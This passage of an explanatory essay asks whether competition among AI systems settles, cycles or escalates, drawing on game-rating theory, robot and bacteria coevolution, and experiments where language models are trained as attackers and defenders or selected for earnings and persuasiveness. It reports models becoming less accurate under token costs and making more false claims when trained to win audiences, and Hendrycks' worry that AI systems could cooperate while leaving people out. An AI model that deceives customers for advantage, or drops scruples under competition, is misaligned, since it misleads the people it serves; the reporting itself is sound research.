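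Human history is also only one case, so it shows that competition can produce kindness but not that it usually does. The same process produced lions that kill cubs, and chimpanzees that help their own troop but viciously attack others.

Hendrycks gives further reasons to doubt that cooperation among AI systems would protect people. Agents return favours when they expect to gain from it, and people may eventually have little to offer AI systems. People rarely cooperate with ravens for the same reason. AI systems would also resemble one another more than they resembled humans, and a group of only AI systems might do better than a mixed group. AI systems could therefore be honest and generous with one another and still leave people out.

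Millidge is more hopeful, partly because language models learn from human writing, which is full of ideas about kindness and justice. These values don't have to evolve from scratch, as they once did. But a system can understand a value without holding it. For example, someone planning a fraud needs to know what honest people expect.

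## Do contests between AI systems have a best strategy or a circle of winners?

If one strategy beats all the others, every competitor has a reason to adopt it, whatever its values. But if strategies beat one another in a circle, a rival will eventually overtake any leader. Most contests contain some of both patterns, and a table of who beats whom can show how much of each.

### Ratings and what they leave out

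Suppose three agents play many games against one another. The table gives the average number of points by which the agent on the left wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | −3 |
| B | −6 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 3 | −6 | 0 |

Averaging each row gives A a rating of 1, B a rating of 0 and C a rating of −1. If these ratings fully explained the results, A would beat B by 1, B would beat C by 1, and A would beat C by 2. Subtracting those predictions from the real results leaves a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which A beats B by 5, B beats C by 5 and C beats A by 5.

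Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that every contest splits in this way if one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides choose from the same set of agents. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be the margin by which $v$ beats $w$. Then

$$\phi(v,w) = \bigl[f(v) - f(w)\bigr] + c(v,w),$$

where $f(v)$ is $v$'s average margin against the whole set and $c$ is the circular part. Each agent's results in the circular part average to zero, so a win over one rival always comes with a loss to another. Rating the agents on the circular part alone would give them all the same score.

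With three agents, the circular part is a single number, a third of the total margin going round the circle, here (6 + 6 + 3)/3 = 5. With $m$ agents, describing it takes $(m-1)(m-2)/2$ numbers, as *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) explains. For ten agents that is 36 numbers, while the ratings supply only nine independent differences, so a leaderboard can leave out a great deal.

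Ratings also depend on who else is competing. If a second copy of C joins the contest above, A's rating falls to 0 and B's rises to 1.5. B now leads, even though no agent plays differently. A developer could exploit this by adding many copies of an agent that its own product beats to a leaderboard. And if customers copied whichever agent ranked first, the number of copies of C would affect whether A's values or B's spread. Balduzzi and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing whole populations. Each side plays its best mix of agents against the other's best mix, and extra copies don't change the result.

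Chess organisations use Elo ratings, which predict a player's chance of winning from the difference between the two players' ratings. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) converts win rates to log-odds, applies the same split to them, and traces Elo's wrong predictions to the circular part.

But a contest can have a circular part without having a circle of winners. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe a case with three players. Say the first beats each of the others 51% of the time, and the second beats the third 99% of the time. The first player is the best because it usually beats both of the others. But if each player plays each opponent once, the first can expect 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02 wins, while the second can expect 0.49 + 0.99 = 1.48. Elo therefore rates the second player higher and wrongly predicts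 that it will usually beat the first. Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two scores instead of one, which ranks all three correctly.

A table also covers only the agents that someone has tested, so it can prove that a circle exists but can't rule one out. Someone who had seen rock and paper but never scissors would conclude that paper was simply better. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent that looks outclassed may belong to a circle nobody has fully observed.

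### The spinning top

AI systems are becoming more skilled, so it matters whether circles grow or shrink as skill rises. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues studied nine games, including Connect Four, noughts and crosses, and Go on tiny boards. For most of these games, they created about 1,000 agents by varying how far ahead a search program looked, and included some that tried to lose.

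To measure circularity, they looked for a mix of agents that no single agent could beat on average. They set the members of that mix aside as the top group, then repeated the process with the remaining agents until none were left. A group of one means a single agent is best at that level. A large group means many agents have strengths and weaknesses that offset one another. The groups were small at the top and bottom and largest in the middle. If height stands for skill and width for circularity, the result looks like a spinning top.

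The likely reason is that there are few ways to play almost perfectly and few ways to lose to everybody, but many ways to be mediocre. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that there can be an enormous number of these mediocre strategies. Go, for example, contains a circle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, each of which beats the next. In their construction, each player first places stones on its own half of the board to signal an identity number. Both players then look up the two numbers in a shared table, and the player listed as the loser loses on purpose. Nobody plays Go like this, so the proof doesn't show that players run into such circles in practice.

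If contests between AI systems have this shape, circles should matter less as the systems improve. But some contests don't have it. In Colonel Blotto, each player divides a fixed number of soldiers among several battlefields and wins each field where it has more. With ten soldiers and five fields, these three plans form a circle:

| Plan | Soldiers on each field | Beats |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Double |
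| Double | 4, 4, 0, 1, 1 | Triple |
| Triple | 3, 3, 3, 1, 0 | Even |

Czarnecki and colleagues found that in Blotto the groups kept growing as skill rose, because a strong player must mix more plans to stay unpredictable. Dividing a security team among several networks looks more like Blotto than like chess, so circles might persist there even between very capable systems.

The argument for the spinning-top shape also starts from what people enjoy. Players want practice to make them better and want room for different styles, so the games that last tend to offer both. Nobody chose the rules of markets or cyberattacks to make them enjoyable, so there is less reason to expect the same shape there.

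Another worry was that the 2020 study used only artificial players. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, found the same shape in more than a billion games between people on two chess sites. *JiangJun* (2023) reports it for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. In the chess data, circularity and the number of players both peaked at about the same level, between ratings of 1300 and 1700. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that circles stop people from improving, because learning to beat one style leaves them open to another. The large number of players in the middle could also be explained by the starting rating, which is usually the same for every newcomer on such sites.

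The width of the spinning top affects how to train an agent. In simulations, Czarnecki and colleagues started with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest agent with one that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through strategies, but those above a critical size, which varied by game, almost always reached the strongest ones. No population was large enough in a purely circular game, while a population of one was enough in a game that followed Elo ratings exactly, so ordinary self-play worked there.

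### Predator and prey robots

Researchers had already met this problem in 1998, when Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved small wheeled robots as predators and prey. They wanted to know whether an arms race would produce better and better robots. A neural network controlled each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm adjusted the strengths of the network's connections. According to *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015), a predator scored 1 if it caught the prey and 0 if it didn't, and the prey scored the reverse.

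It didn't do so reliably. The populations could cycle among strategies that gave only a temporary advantage. Each change helped against the current opponent, but both sides eventually returned to strategies much like those they had abandoned.

To test whether a contest has a best strategy or a circle of winners, Nolfi and Floreano used what they called a master tournament, in which the best robot of each generation competes against the best opponents of every generation, past and future. Scores against current opponents alone can't distinguish the two.

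One remedy was to keep the old opponents. In the 1990s Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew introduced a "hall of fame", an archive of the best individual from each generation, which all later individuals must compete against. When Nolfi and Floreano tried it, their robots improved against those in the archive. But they were less effective than robots evolved without it, according to *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019). As the archive grows, current opponents count for less, and the robots can come to specialise in beating a collection of similar old ones.

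Simione and Nolfi found a method that worked better. They simulated 80 predator robots and 80 prey robots, which took turns evolving. Before each phase, the program grouped the opponents by which robots did well against them and picked the strongest from each group, giving ten opponents with different weaknesses. Ten robots then evolved against those ten for 100 generations. Afterwards, the program tested the new robots and the original 80 against all 80 opponents and kept the best 80, giving more weight to success against strong opponents. This usually eliminated robots that had improved against the ten by getting worse against the other 70.

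This continued for 150,000 generations. A predator's score ran from 0 to 1 and was higher the sooner it caught the prey. Predators from the last generation scored only about 0.25 against prey of their own time but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The final prey also did better against early predators, scoring about 0.9, compared with 0.75 against predators of their own time. Both sides also improved against future opponents they had never met, so they hadn't only learned to beat old rivals. Predators got better at catching prey from the final generation until about generation 80,000, and prey got better at escaping the final predators until about generation 120,000.

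When robots faced all 80 opponents throughout, with none held back for a later test, there was no evidence of lasting progress. A simplified version of the full method kept the test on unfamiliar opponents but dropped the careful choice of opponents and the extra weight for strong ones. Its robots still progressed, though the final ones were worse than those from the full method. The test on unfamiliar opponents therefore seems to have made the main difference, although there were only five runs of each version.

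None of the populations settled, and even at the end robots were still finding ways to do better against their current opponents. With the check in place, the result was an arms race, but it depended on a designer who kept discarding robots that were winning for the wrong reasons.

### AlphaStar's league and later self-play

The best-known large-scale attempt to avoid circles was AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II and described in 2019. In StarCraft, an army that easily beats one opponent may lose badly to another. The AlphaStar team found that self-play was "more forgetful" in such a game, so they trained agents against all the previous players in what they called a league. They also added "exploiters", agents that looked for weaknesses in others. The final league had 900 agents, and AlphaStar reached the level of the top human players.

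The league's results fit the spinning top only loosely. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) reports that the number of circular relations an agent took part in was strongly correlated with its strength, but not in games such as Hex. Czarnecki and colleagues add that the results reflect AlphaStar's training as much as StarCraft. Later agents had trained to beat the earliest ones, so the earliest ones lost to almost every other agent.

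Later research has helped to explain why AlphaStar's league worked. The theory of Czarnecki and colleagues implies that the archive must cover the styles of play near the agents' current level of skill, but can omit much weaker ones. An agent that starts out strong, perhaps because it learned from human games, begins nearer the narrow tip and needs less variety in its opponents. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing before they compete at anything, so they may often start above the widest part too.

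Balduzzi and colleagues tested a less obvious remedy, training each agent only against rivals that it already beats or ties with. Training rock to do better against paper makes it more like scissors, so if every agent works on its weaknesses, the agents become more alike. Training rock against scissors instead makes it a more extreme rock. In Blotto and a related game, this method produced stronger populations than self-play did, but it produces a varied team rather than a single best agent. A company that could deploy several agents and choose among them would benefit more from such a team than a company that had to pick one.

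*A-PSRO* (2023) reports that programs that learn by small improvements still often get stuck in the circular part of real games. Some learning rules that look ahead can settle even in purely circular games, but only if all the players use a suitable rule.

### Programs that fight inside a computer

*Digital Red Queen*, published in January 2026, shows what happens when a language model invents programs for the game Core War. In Core War, two or more programs share the memory of a simulated computer and take turns running one instruction each. A program wins by making its opponents crash, for example by writing an invalid instruction where an opponent is about to read. Programs can also copy themselves or rewrite their own code during a battle.

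The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, to write and modify the programs. As a baseline, they evolved one program against each of 294 human-written programs. Taken together, these specialists beat or tied with 96.3% of the human-written programs. But a typical specialist beat or tied with only 27.9% of them, because it had adapted to a single opponent.

In the main experiment, the model evolved a program to beat a starting program, then another to beat both, and so on. Old champions stayed in the contest unchanged. Within each round, the search kept the best program of each behavioural type, such as those that ran many processes at once or those that spread across a lot of memory. A mediocre program of an unusual type could therefore survive long enough to lead to a better one. The team did 96 runs, each with a different starting program.

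The champions faced 317 human-written programs that hadn't been used in training. The share that a champion could beat or tie with rose over the rounds, and one program from these runs beat about 80% of them. Champions from different runs also became more alike in how well they did against each human-written program, but their code stayed as varied as at the start. AI agents could likewise converge on one way of competing while their values remained different.

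The team also varied how many past champions each new program faced. They counted circles, meaning groups of three champions in which each beat one of the other two and lost to the other. Training new programs against up to ten past champions produced 77% fewer circles than training them against only the latest one.

The results are weaker evidence that competition between AI systems will settle on a single way of behaving. Within each run, champions changed less from round to round as the run went on, but part of this slowdown is built into the method. The newest champion is one of two opponents in the second round and one of ten in the tenth, so each new champion alters the task less than the one before. Later programs therefore have less reason to change.

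That doesn't explain why separate runs converged, since each had its own champions. The researchers suggest all the runs are moving towards one general-purpose way of fighting. But every run used the same language model with the same instructions, which may have limited the kinds of program that could appear. Some of the convergence may also come from how it was measured, because programs that beat nearly all the human-written ones will have similar results even if they fight in different ways.

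The convergence was also slow, and it showed up only in the average over many runs. The researchers fitted the amount of change per round with a curve of the form

$$s(t) = a - b\ln t,$$

where $t$ is the number of rounds. This reaches zero at $t = e^{a/b}$, so full convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds. For example, if the amount of change fell from 100 in round 1 to 80 in round 10, it would be 60 in round 100 and wouldn't reach zero until round 100,000. The experiment covered only a small part of such a curve, so nobody can be sure that the trend would continue. If it did, the programs would go on changing for a very long time, only more and more slowly.

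### Competition without old rivals

In the robot and Core War experiments, the researchers decided which opponents each agent had to face. Real competitors mostly face their current rivals, and preparing for any others can put them at a disadvantage. Suppose a defence against an old trick reduces an agent's earnings by 2 a year, and falling for the trick reduces them by 50. The defence is worth having only while the chance of meeting the trick in a year is above 4%. Once the trick becomes rarer than that, agents without the defence earn more and replace those that have it. The trick then starts to work again, and some agent brings it back.

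How often winning strategies go in circles will depend on whether old rivals disappear. A shop's pricing agent will never again meet a competitor that went bankrupt, so it loses nothing by forgetting how to beat it. But old hacking tools stay on the internet, and anyone who drops a defence against them can be attacked again. Security systems are therefore more likely than pricing agents to make lasting progress, even though attackers and defenders may never stop adapting to each other.

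Core War also suggests that competitors may not need to practise against old rivals to make some progress. Programs became more general even when each new one trained against only the latest champion. But the search in every round started from all the past champions, so no good idea was lost. AI companies also keep old models and code, so they are more like the Core War researchers than like a species, which can't bring back a trait from a stored copy.

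A company could also set up its own tests. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) evolves AI agents together with the AI evaluators that grade them. If agents and evaluators only had to satisfy each other, both could change without the work getting better. So a new evaluator replaces the old one only if it scores higher on a fixed set of examples with known answers. In some experiments, a new evaluator also earns credit for rejecting poor work that an earlier one had accepted, so that work serves as a kind of archive of past mistakes. The resulting agent solved 82.1% of a set of programming tasks kept out of the search, compared with 75.0% for an agent evolved with fixed evaluation.

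This works because programming tasks have checkable answers. Scientific writing had no such test, so Iacob and colleagues could identify the best writer only within each period, according to the evaluator in use at the time. They needed outside judges to compare writers from different periods. Businesses that compete for customers' attention or trust face a similar problem, because what wins customers this year may not have won them five years ago.

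Even a company that can run such tests may not want to pay for them. Its customers care whether its agent beats the rivals they might otherwise choose, and very few will ask how it would have done against a discontinued product. An independent tester could keep old agents running and keep some opponents in reserve, as Simione and Nolfi did. But the results would affect which agents spread only if customers or regulators acted on them.

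It is also unclear how well these experiments predict what happens when all competitors adapt at once. In Core War, each new program faced champions that could not adapt. The researchers point out that real populations adapt in parallel, not along a single line of descent. When old rivals can also learn, an archive of their past versions may be a poor guide to what they will do next.

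## Do costs bring an arms race to a halt?

In the simple trait race, rising costs stopped both sides at 10. Biologists can check whether real arms races end this way by studying bacteria and the viruses that infect them. Both evolve within days, each adapting while the other does. Researchers can also freeze samples and revive them later to test a virus against bacteria that lived weeks before or after it.

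### The time-shift test

In a time-shift experiment, biologists test a population against opponents from its past, present and future (Penczykowski, Laine and Koskella, *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales*, 2015). Ellen Decaestecker's work on water fleas was an example, and the tournaments between robots of different generations used the same idea.

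The percentages below are invented. They stand for the share of bacteria that resist viruses from each period.

| Viruses come from | Arms race | Fluctuating selection, bacteria ahead | Fluctuating selection, viruses ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bacteria's past | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| The same time | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| The bacteria's future | 20% | 40% | 80% |

In an arms race, viruses keep getting better at infecting bacteria, so bacteria resist past viruses best and future ones worst. Under fluctuating selection, each side adapts to whatever is common now, so bacteria resist viruses from their own time noticeably better or worse than past and future ones. Jdeed, Kravchuk and Tikunova (2025) explain in *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* that the difference favours whichever side adapts faster. The water fleas fit the pattern for fluctuating selection, since parasites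 from their own time infected them best.

The test can mislead if it covers too short a period. *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites* points out that fluctuating selection may include periods of escalation, and someone who sampled only one of those periods would mistake it for an arms race. The table also leaves out a form of fluctuation in which the number of opponents each side can beat rises for a while and then falls. Researchers need samples from many dates to see that pattern.

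### Races that the virus lost

Most early experiments used a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and its arms races with viruses were short. In *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*, Koskella and Brockhurst (2014) report that they lasted between half a round and one and a half rounds, where a full round means that the bacteria evolve resistance and the virus then overcomes it. Every race ended with the bacteria evolving resistance that the virus could not overcome.

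Richard Lenski and Bruce Levin attributed the result to an asymmetry in what each side could evolve, and costs had little to do with it. A virus has to attach to a particular molecule on the cell's surface. Many mutations in the cell can alter or remove that molecule, but very few mutations in the virus let it attach to the altered version or to something else. Dennehy (2012), in *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?*, gives their estimate for a 15-millilitre culture. Suitable virus mutants would appear at a rate of 0.000016 an hour, an average wait of 62,500 hours, or just over seven years.

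The virus often survived even after it had lost the arms race, probably because some vulnerable bacteria persisted in films on the vessel walls. When two researchers prevented these films from forming by regularly moving the culture to a fresh vessel, the virus died out.

The asymmetry does not always hold. The *E. coli* strain had spent many years in laboratories and has defects in a surface molecule that many viruses attach to, which may have left less room than usual for the bacteria and the virus to evolve against each other. In a later experiment with the same strain, a virus evolved the ability to attach to a second surface molecule, and a long arms race followed. Some bacteria also store fragments of viral DNA and destroy any DNA that matches. This defence puts them at a disadvantage because the virus has many ways to escape it, since a small change in the matching stretch can be enough.

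### When resistance becomes too expensive

In 2002 Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey reported a much longer race, between the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and the virus Φ2. The bacteria came to resist more and more types of virus, and the viruses came to infect more and more types of bacteria. Experiments with this pair have run for about 450 bacterial generations without either side winning outright.

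This arms race later gave way to fluctuation, as Brockhurst and colleagues noted. Koskella and Brockhurst place the change at about 250 generations, so anyone who had stopped the experiment at 200 would have seen no sign that the race would end.

*Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (Hall, Scanlan and colleagues, 2011) attributes the change to rising costs. The bacteria resist by altering surface molecules that they need for other things, and viruses that can infect many types of bacteria seem to grow more slowly. Dennehy notes that some populations already contained bacteria that resisted every virus and viruses that infected every bacterium. So, unlike the *E. coli* viruses, the two sides had not run out of useful mutations, but something kept those mutations from taking over.

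Costs led to fluctuation rather than the standstill seen in the trait race because a defence that the enemy can already get through is worth nothing, whereas an extra unit in the trait race always brought the same advantage. Suppose an attack succeeds whenever the attacker's level is at least as high as the defender's. A successful attack takes 5 from the defender and gives it to the attacker, and each level costs either side 2. The two take turns to choose their best reply. Starting from zero, the defender goes to level 1, the attacker follows, the defender goes to 2 and the attacker follows again. Level 3 would cost the defender 6, which is more than the 5 it loses to an attack, so it drops to zero. The attacker no longer needs its weapons and drops to zero as well, and then the climb starts again. At a cost of 0.8 a level, they reach level 6 before dropping back to zero. At any cost above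 5 a level, the defender never builds any defences.

In *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014) studied a fuller model, in which host and parasite populations grow and shrink as they evolve. They varied only the host's cost of resisting many types of parasite.

| Cost of broad resistance | Outcome in the model |
|---|---|
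| Highest | Both sides stay as narrow as possible |
| Lower | Both settle at a middle level, or several types coexist |
| Lower still | Both broaden and narrow in cycles |
| Lowest | Both climb to the broadest level the model allows |

So a single cost can decide whether the same two competitors settle, cycle or escalate. (Even the last row ends in a standstill, but only because the model puts a ceiling on breadth.)

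They also tested this with *P. fluorescens* and its virus. Six populations got plenty of food and six got a tenth as much, and each ran for 24 days. For each population, the team then tested 120 virus samples against 120 bacteria samples, or 14,400 pairings. Five of the six well-fed populations showed signs of an arms race, compared with two of the six poorly fed ones. In three of the poorly fed populations, the range of bacteria the virus could infect and the range of viruses the bacteria could resist changed significantly over time, but in no consistent direction. Bacteria with broad resistance appeared there, but bacteria with narrower resistance often replaced them.

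More food makes resistance less of a burden. It also makes the bacteria more numerous, so they meet viruses more often and benefit more from resistance. The experiment could not separate these two effects, but in the model each was enough to shift a population from cycling to an arms race.

The cost of resistance also depends on which part of the bacterium the virus attacks. Jdeed and colleagues describe an experiment on a related bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, with six viruses. Some attach to hair-like structures that the bacterium uses to move. Bacteria that escaped by losing those structures moved badly, and these viruses produced fluctuating selection. The viruses that attach to molecules in the outer coat produced arms races.

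### Soil, unsteady food and a second virus

Bacteria don't usually live in test tubes of rich broth. In 2011 Pedro Gómez and Buckling put *P. fluorescens* and its virus into soil with other soil microbes. Waters reports in *Evolution outside the lab* that the bacteria and virus evolved as fast as in a test tube, but the bacteria lost their resistance to the first viruses as they gained resistance to the current ones. This fluctuation appeared from the start, without a long arms race first. Broad resistance harms the bacteria far more in soil than in broth, which fits the explanation that costs halt the arms race.

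A follow-up suggests that explanation is incomplete. Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015), in *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, kept some populations in undisturbed compost, stirred others once a day, and continually shook others in a mixture of soil and water. After two weeks, bacteria in the first two groups resisted viruses from their own time better than earlier or later ones, while the shaken populations were in an arms race. Adding nutrients to compost increased the number of bacteria but didn't produce an arms race.

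Gómez and colleagues think shaking matters because it makes bacteria and viruses meet more often, so broad resistance is more useful. The added nutrients had no such effect, possibly because they lowered the number of viruses. The shaken populations also lived in bottles of liquid instead of trays of compost, so mixing may not be the whole reason for the difference.

Rapidly changing conditions can also slow an arms race. Harrison, Laine and colleagues (2013), in *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps*, moved cultures to fresh broth every two days, 16 times. Some cultures alternated between rich broth and broth a tenth as strong, switching at every move, every second move or every fourth. Others always got broth of average strength. Compared with a constant supply, resistance evolved more slowly under the fastest switching and faster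 under the slowest. Resistance also protected against the fewest types of virus under the fastest switching.

The explanation is how long a helpful mutation needs to take over. In rich broth with the virus present, it needed about three and a half moves, or 26 generations. In poor broth, no mutation took over within ten moves. When the food changed at every move, each spell in rich broth ended before a resistant type had finished spreading.

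In another case, only one side stopped improving. *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution* (Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues, 2022) used two versions of Φ2 that differed at only eight places in their DNA. With either version alone, 12 populations of bacteria went through the usual arms race over 12 days. With both together, the viruses kept improving but the bacteria gained no further resistance after the fourth day. About 91% of the bacteria sampled resisted viruses from the same point in the experiment, but that share fell over time. The first version could still infect bacteria that had evolved resistance to the second, so a single change in the bacteria was often not enough to stop both.

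The presence of other species can have a similar effect. In *Bacteria–phage (co)evolution is constrained in a synthetic community across multiple bacteria–phage pairs*, 54% of the bacteria of one species resisted the original virus after two weeks without other species. Among other species, resistance first appeared in week six, and only in about 4% of the bacteria.

### Language models trained to attack and defend

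Developers now train language models to attack other language models, so that the defending model learns to resist. When both sides learn at the same time, the training is a small arms race. Experiments published since 2025 have produced different results on whether the gains last.

The best evidence of lasting progress comes from OpenAI. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together. The attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to counter its attacks, and recovered when the attacker found new ones. The researchers then ran a kind of time-shift test, matching attackers and defenders saved at different stages of training. Later attackers did better against almost every defender. The defenders' score on a separate set of tests also rose almost steadily. By the standard that biologists use for bacteria, this was an arms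 race. An attacker trained against a defender that didn't learn became good at beating that defender but did worse against others.

A smaller experiment went less well for the defender. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the defender learned its final training examples perfectly, yet 57% to 65% of attacks still succeeded in the last four iterations, compared with 51% to 67% in a parallel run where the defender never learned. Halfway through, the learning defender had been ahead by 3 to 11 percentage points at five of six measurements, so it seems to have lost an advantage. But the researchers ran each version only once, and chance could explain a gap of that size.

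Over the three rounds in *CHASE* (2026), the share of attacks that got past the defender rose from 51% to 62% and then 76%. But the attacks became much less convincing, with scores falling from 4.8 to 2.4 on a five-point scale. A stricter measure of attack success fell from 47% to 24% and then 22%, so most of the defender's gain came in one step. The attacker faced a trade-off like the one that slows viruses, because the attacks that got through no longer served their original purpose as well.

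There is also a theoretical argument that such training has a safe end point. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had one model play both attacker and defender, and it came to resist attacks better than models trained on a fixed collection of them. They also proved that if the two roles reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely. If a refusal scores 0 and a harmful answer scores less than 0, a defender could average 0 by refusing everything, so at equilibrium it must average at least 0. If any prompt drew a harmful answer, the attacker could push that average below 0 by sending that prompt every time, so the two would not be in equilibrium.

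The proof doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium. Learners in zero-sum games often circle one without reaching it. Also, "safe" here means whatever the scoring model classifies as safe.

We can learn little about a long race from any of these runs. In *P. fluorescens* and its virus, costs changed the pattern only after about 250 generations, and three rounds of training would be equivalent to a small part of that.

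### Which brakes would act on AI agents

Computing is the closest thing AI has to food, and attack and defence already use a lot of it. OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, searching automatically for ways round the safeguards of GPT-5.6. That would take about 1,000 such chips a month. Wallace and colleagues used roughly as much computing to train their attacker as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. If AI agents behave like the bacteria, cheap and plentiful computing should favour an arms race, and scarcity should favour fluctuation. A large developer might therefore see an arms race while a small firm sees fluctuation, because the small firm would be more likely to drop a defence once the attack it was meant for had become rare.

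Trade-offs do less to slow an arms race between AI agents, because designers can sometimes remove them. When Liu and colleagues rewarded their model only for winning the game, it was safe and rarely refused harmless requests, but its ordinary conversation could get worse. To prevent this, they added examples of good ordinary answers to the training. A bacterium whose new surface molecule slows its growth has to wait for another chance mutation to fix the problem.

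Other trade-offs are inherent in the task. An agent without access to a bank account can't be tricked into emptying it, but it can't pay the bills either, much like the bacterium that escapes a virus by giving up the means to move. More training won't remove this trade-off, but the owner could add a human check, which would cause some delay.

The results with bacteria suggest that whether attackers of computer systems have the advantage depends on the kind of defence. People often say that attackers have it because they need only one gap, while the defender must close them all. But taking away a permission defeats a whole class of attacks at once, like losing the molecule that the virus attaches to. Training a model to recognise known attacks is more like storing fragments of viral DNA, because an attacker may escape with a small variation. The experiment with two viruses suggests that a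 defender can also fall behind if different attacks call for different defences.

The comparison with bacteria fails most clearly in how defences spread. A resistant bacterium needed about 26 generations to take over a culture, and a spell of poor food could interrupt the takeover. A company can give a new defence to every copy of its model on the same day. OpenAI says it reproduces each reported gap, fixes it and tests again. A bad quarter might delay work on a defence, but it wouldn't undo one already installed.

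Defences spread more slowly between companies, and some customers keep running old versions. Like the bacteria on the vessel walls, those customers keep old attacks worth using. Copying also makes agents alike, so one successful attack may work on all of them. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine models, the attacks it found for one didn't always work on the others. A varied population of agents would be harder to defeat all at once, but each kind would need separate repairs.

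These differences matter for values too. Hendrycks expects scruples to become rarer because they put an agent at a disadvantage, just as broad resistance does to a bacterium. Better training could remove some of that disadvantage. For example, an agent that refuses to help with fraud may also turn away honest customers whose requests look suspicious, and a developer can teach it to tell them apart. The rest of the disadvantage is the money the agent could have made from fraud, which no training can recover without removing the scruple.

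## Does competition change what language-model agents are disposed to do?

Competition might remove an agent's scruple against fraud without anyone deciding to, though an owner could also remove it to make more money. Researchers have tested this kind of change on language models in experiments where people copy successful instructions, a model trains on successful outputs, or an agent rewrites its own prompt based on what succeeded. Behaviour often got worse in some way, but it is much less clear that the models' goals changed.

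### Selection among prompts

In the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, started with a balance of 1,000 and earned 100 per answer, right or wrong. One version fined agents 500 for each wrong answer, so an agent needed 80% accuracy to break even. An agent with the initial accuracy of 37% lost an average of 215 a round. The other version charged agents 1 for every token of output. An agent that used the initial average of 309 tokens lost 209 a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Accuracy had no effect on earnings in this version, and it fell from 37% to 10%.

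Accuracy and token use tend to rise together, so selection on one also changes the other. Sonnet 4.6 multiplied five-digit numbers much more reliably when it wrote out the steps. Prompts that discouraged this saved tokens but produced wrong answers. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was still 0.78 in the version where the experimenters removed and copied agents at random, so selection did not create the correlation.

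That random version, called the neutral condition, also controls for mutation bias. Sonnet 4.6 reworded the prompts, and it might tend to change them in one direction whatever the market rewards. Even without selection, accuracy ended at 67% and token use rose from 310 to 383, perhaps by chance or because the rewording tended to add advice to work carefully. Competition may therefore not explain all of the improvement to 94% in the first market. Accuracy there still ended significantly above the neutral level, but token use, at 443, did not. The collapse in the second market is better evidence of selection, because accuracy fell there while it drifted up in the neutral condition.

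Selection also eliminated most of the original variety. Each run began with 20 differently worded prompts. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every agent at the end descended from one of them. This never happened in the neutral condition, where an average of 6.7 founding prompts still had descendants. If the founding prompts had also differed in an instruction unrelated to token use, such as how to treat customers, usually only one version of that instruction would have remained after 25 rounds.

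None of this changed Sonnet 4.6 itself, and deleting the final prompts would restore its original behaviour. But customers deal with the model and its prompt together, so for them the agent has become worse. Most customers would stop paying for arithmetic that is wrong nine times out of ten, so the result is a better guide to services whose quality buyers cannot easily check, such as advice.

### Training on what an audience prefers

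Training changes the model itself. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o mini played 20 people with different life stories, who each chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message most of them preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each message.

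They tested the trained models on new products, candidates and stories. GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims and other problems, although the instructions had told the models to stay truthful. These are the results for the second method:

| Model and task | Contests won against the untrained model | False messages before training | False messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
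| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

In one sales pitch, for example, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. Training did make the Llama model's pitches more persuasive, as people preferred them to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%.

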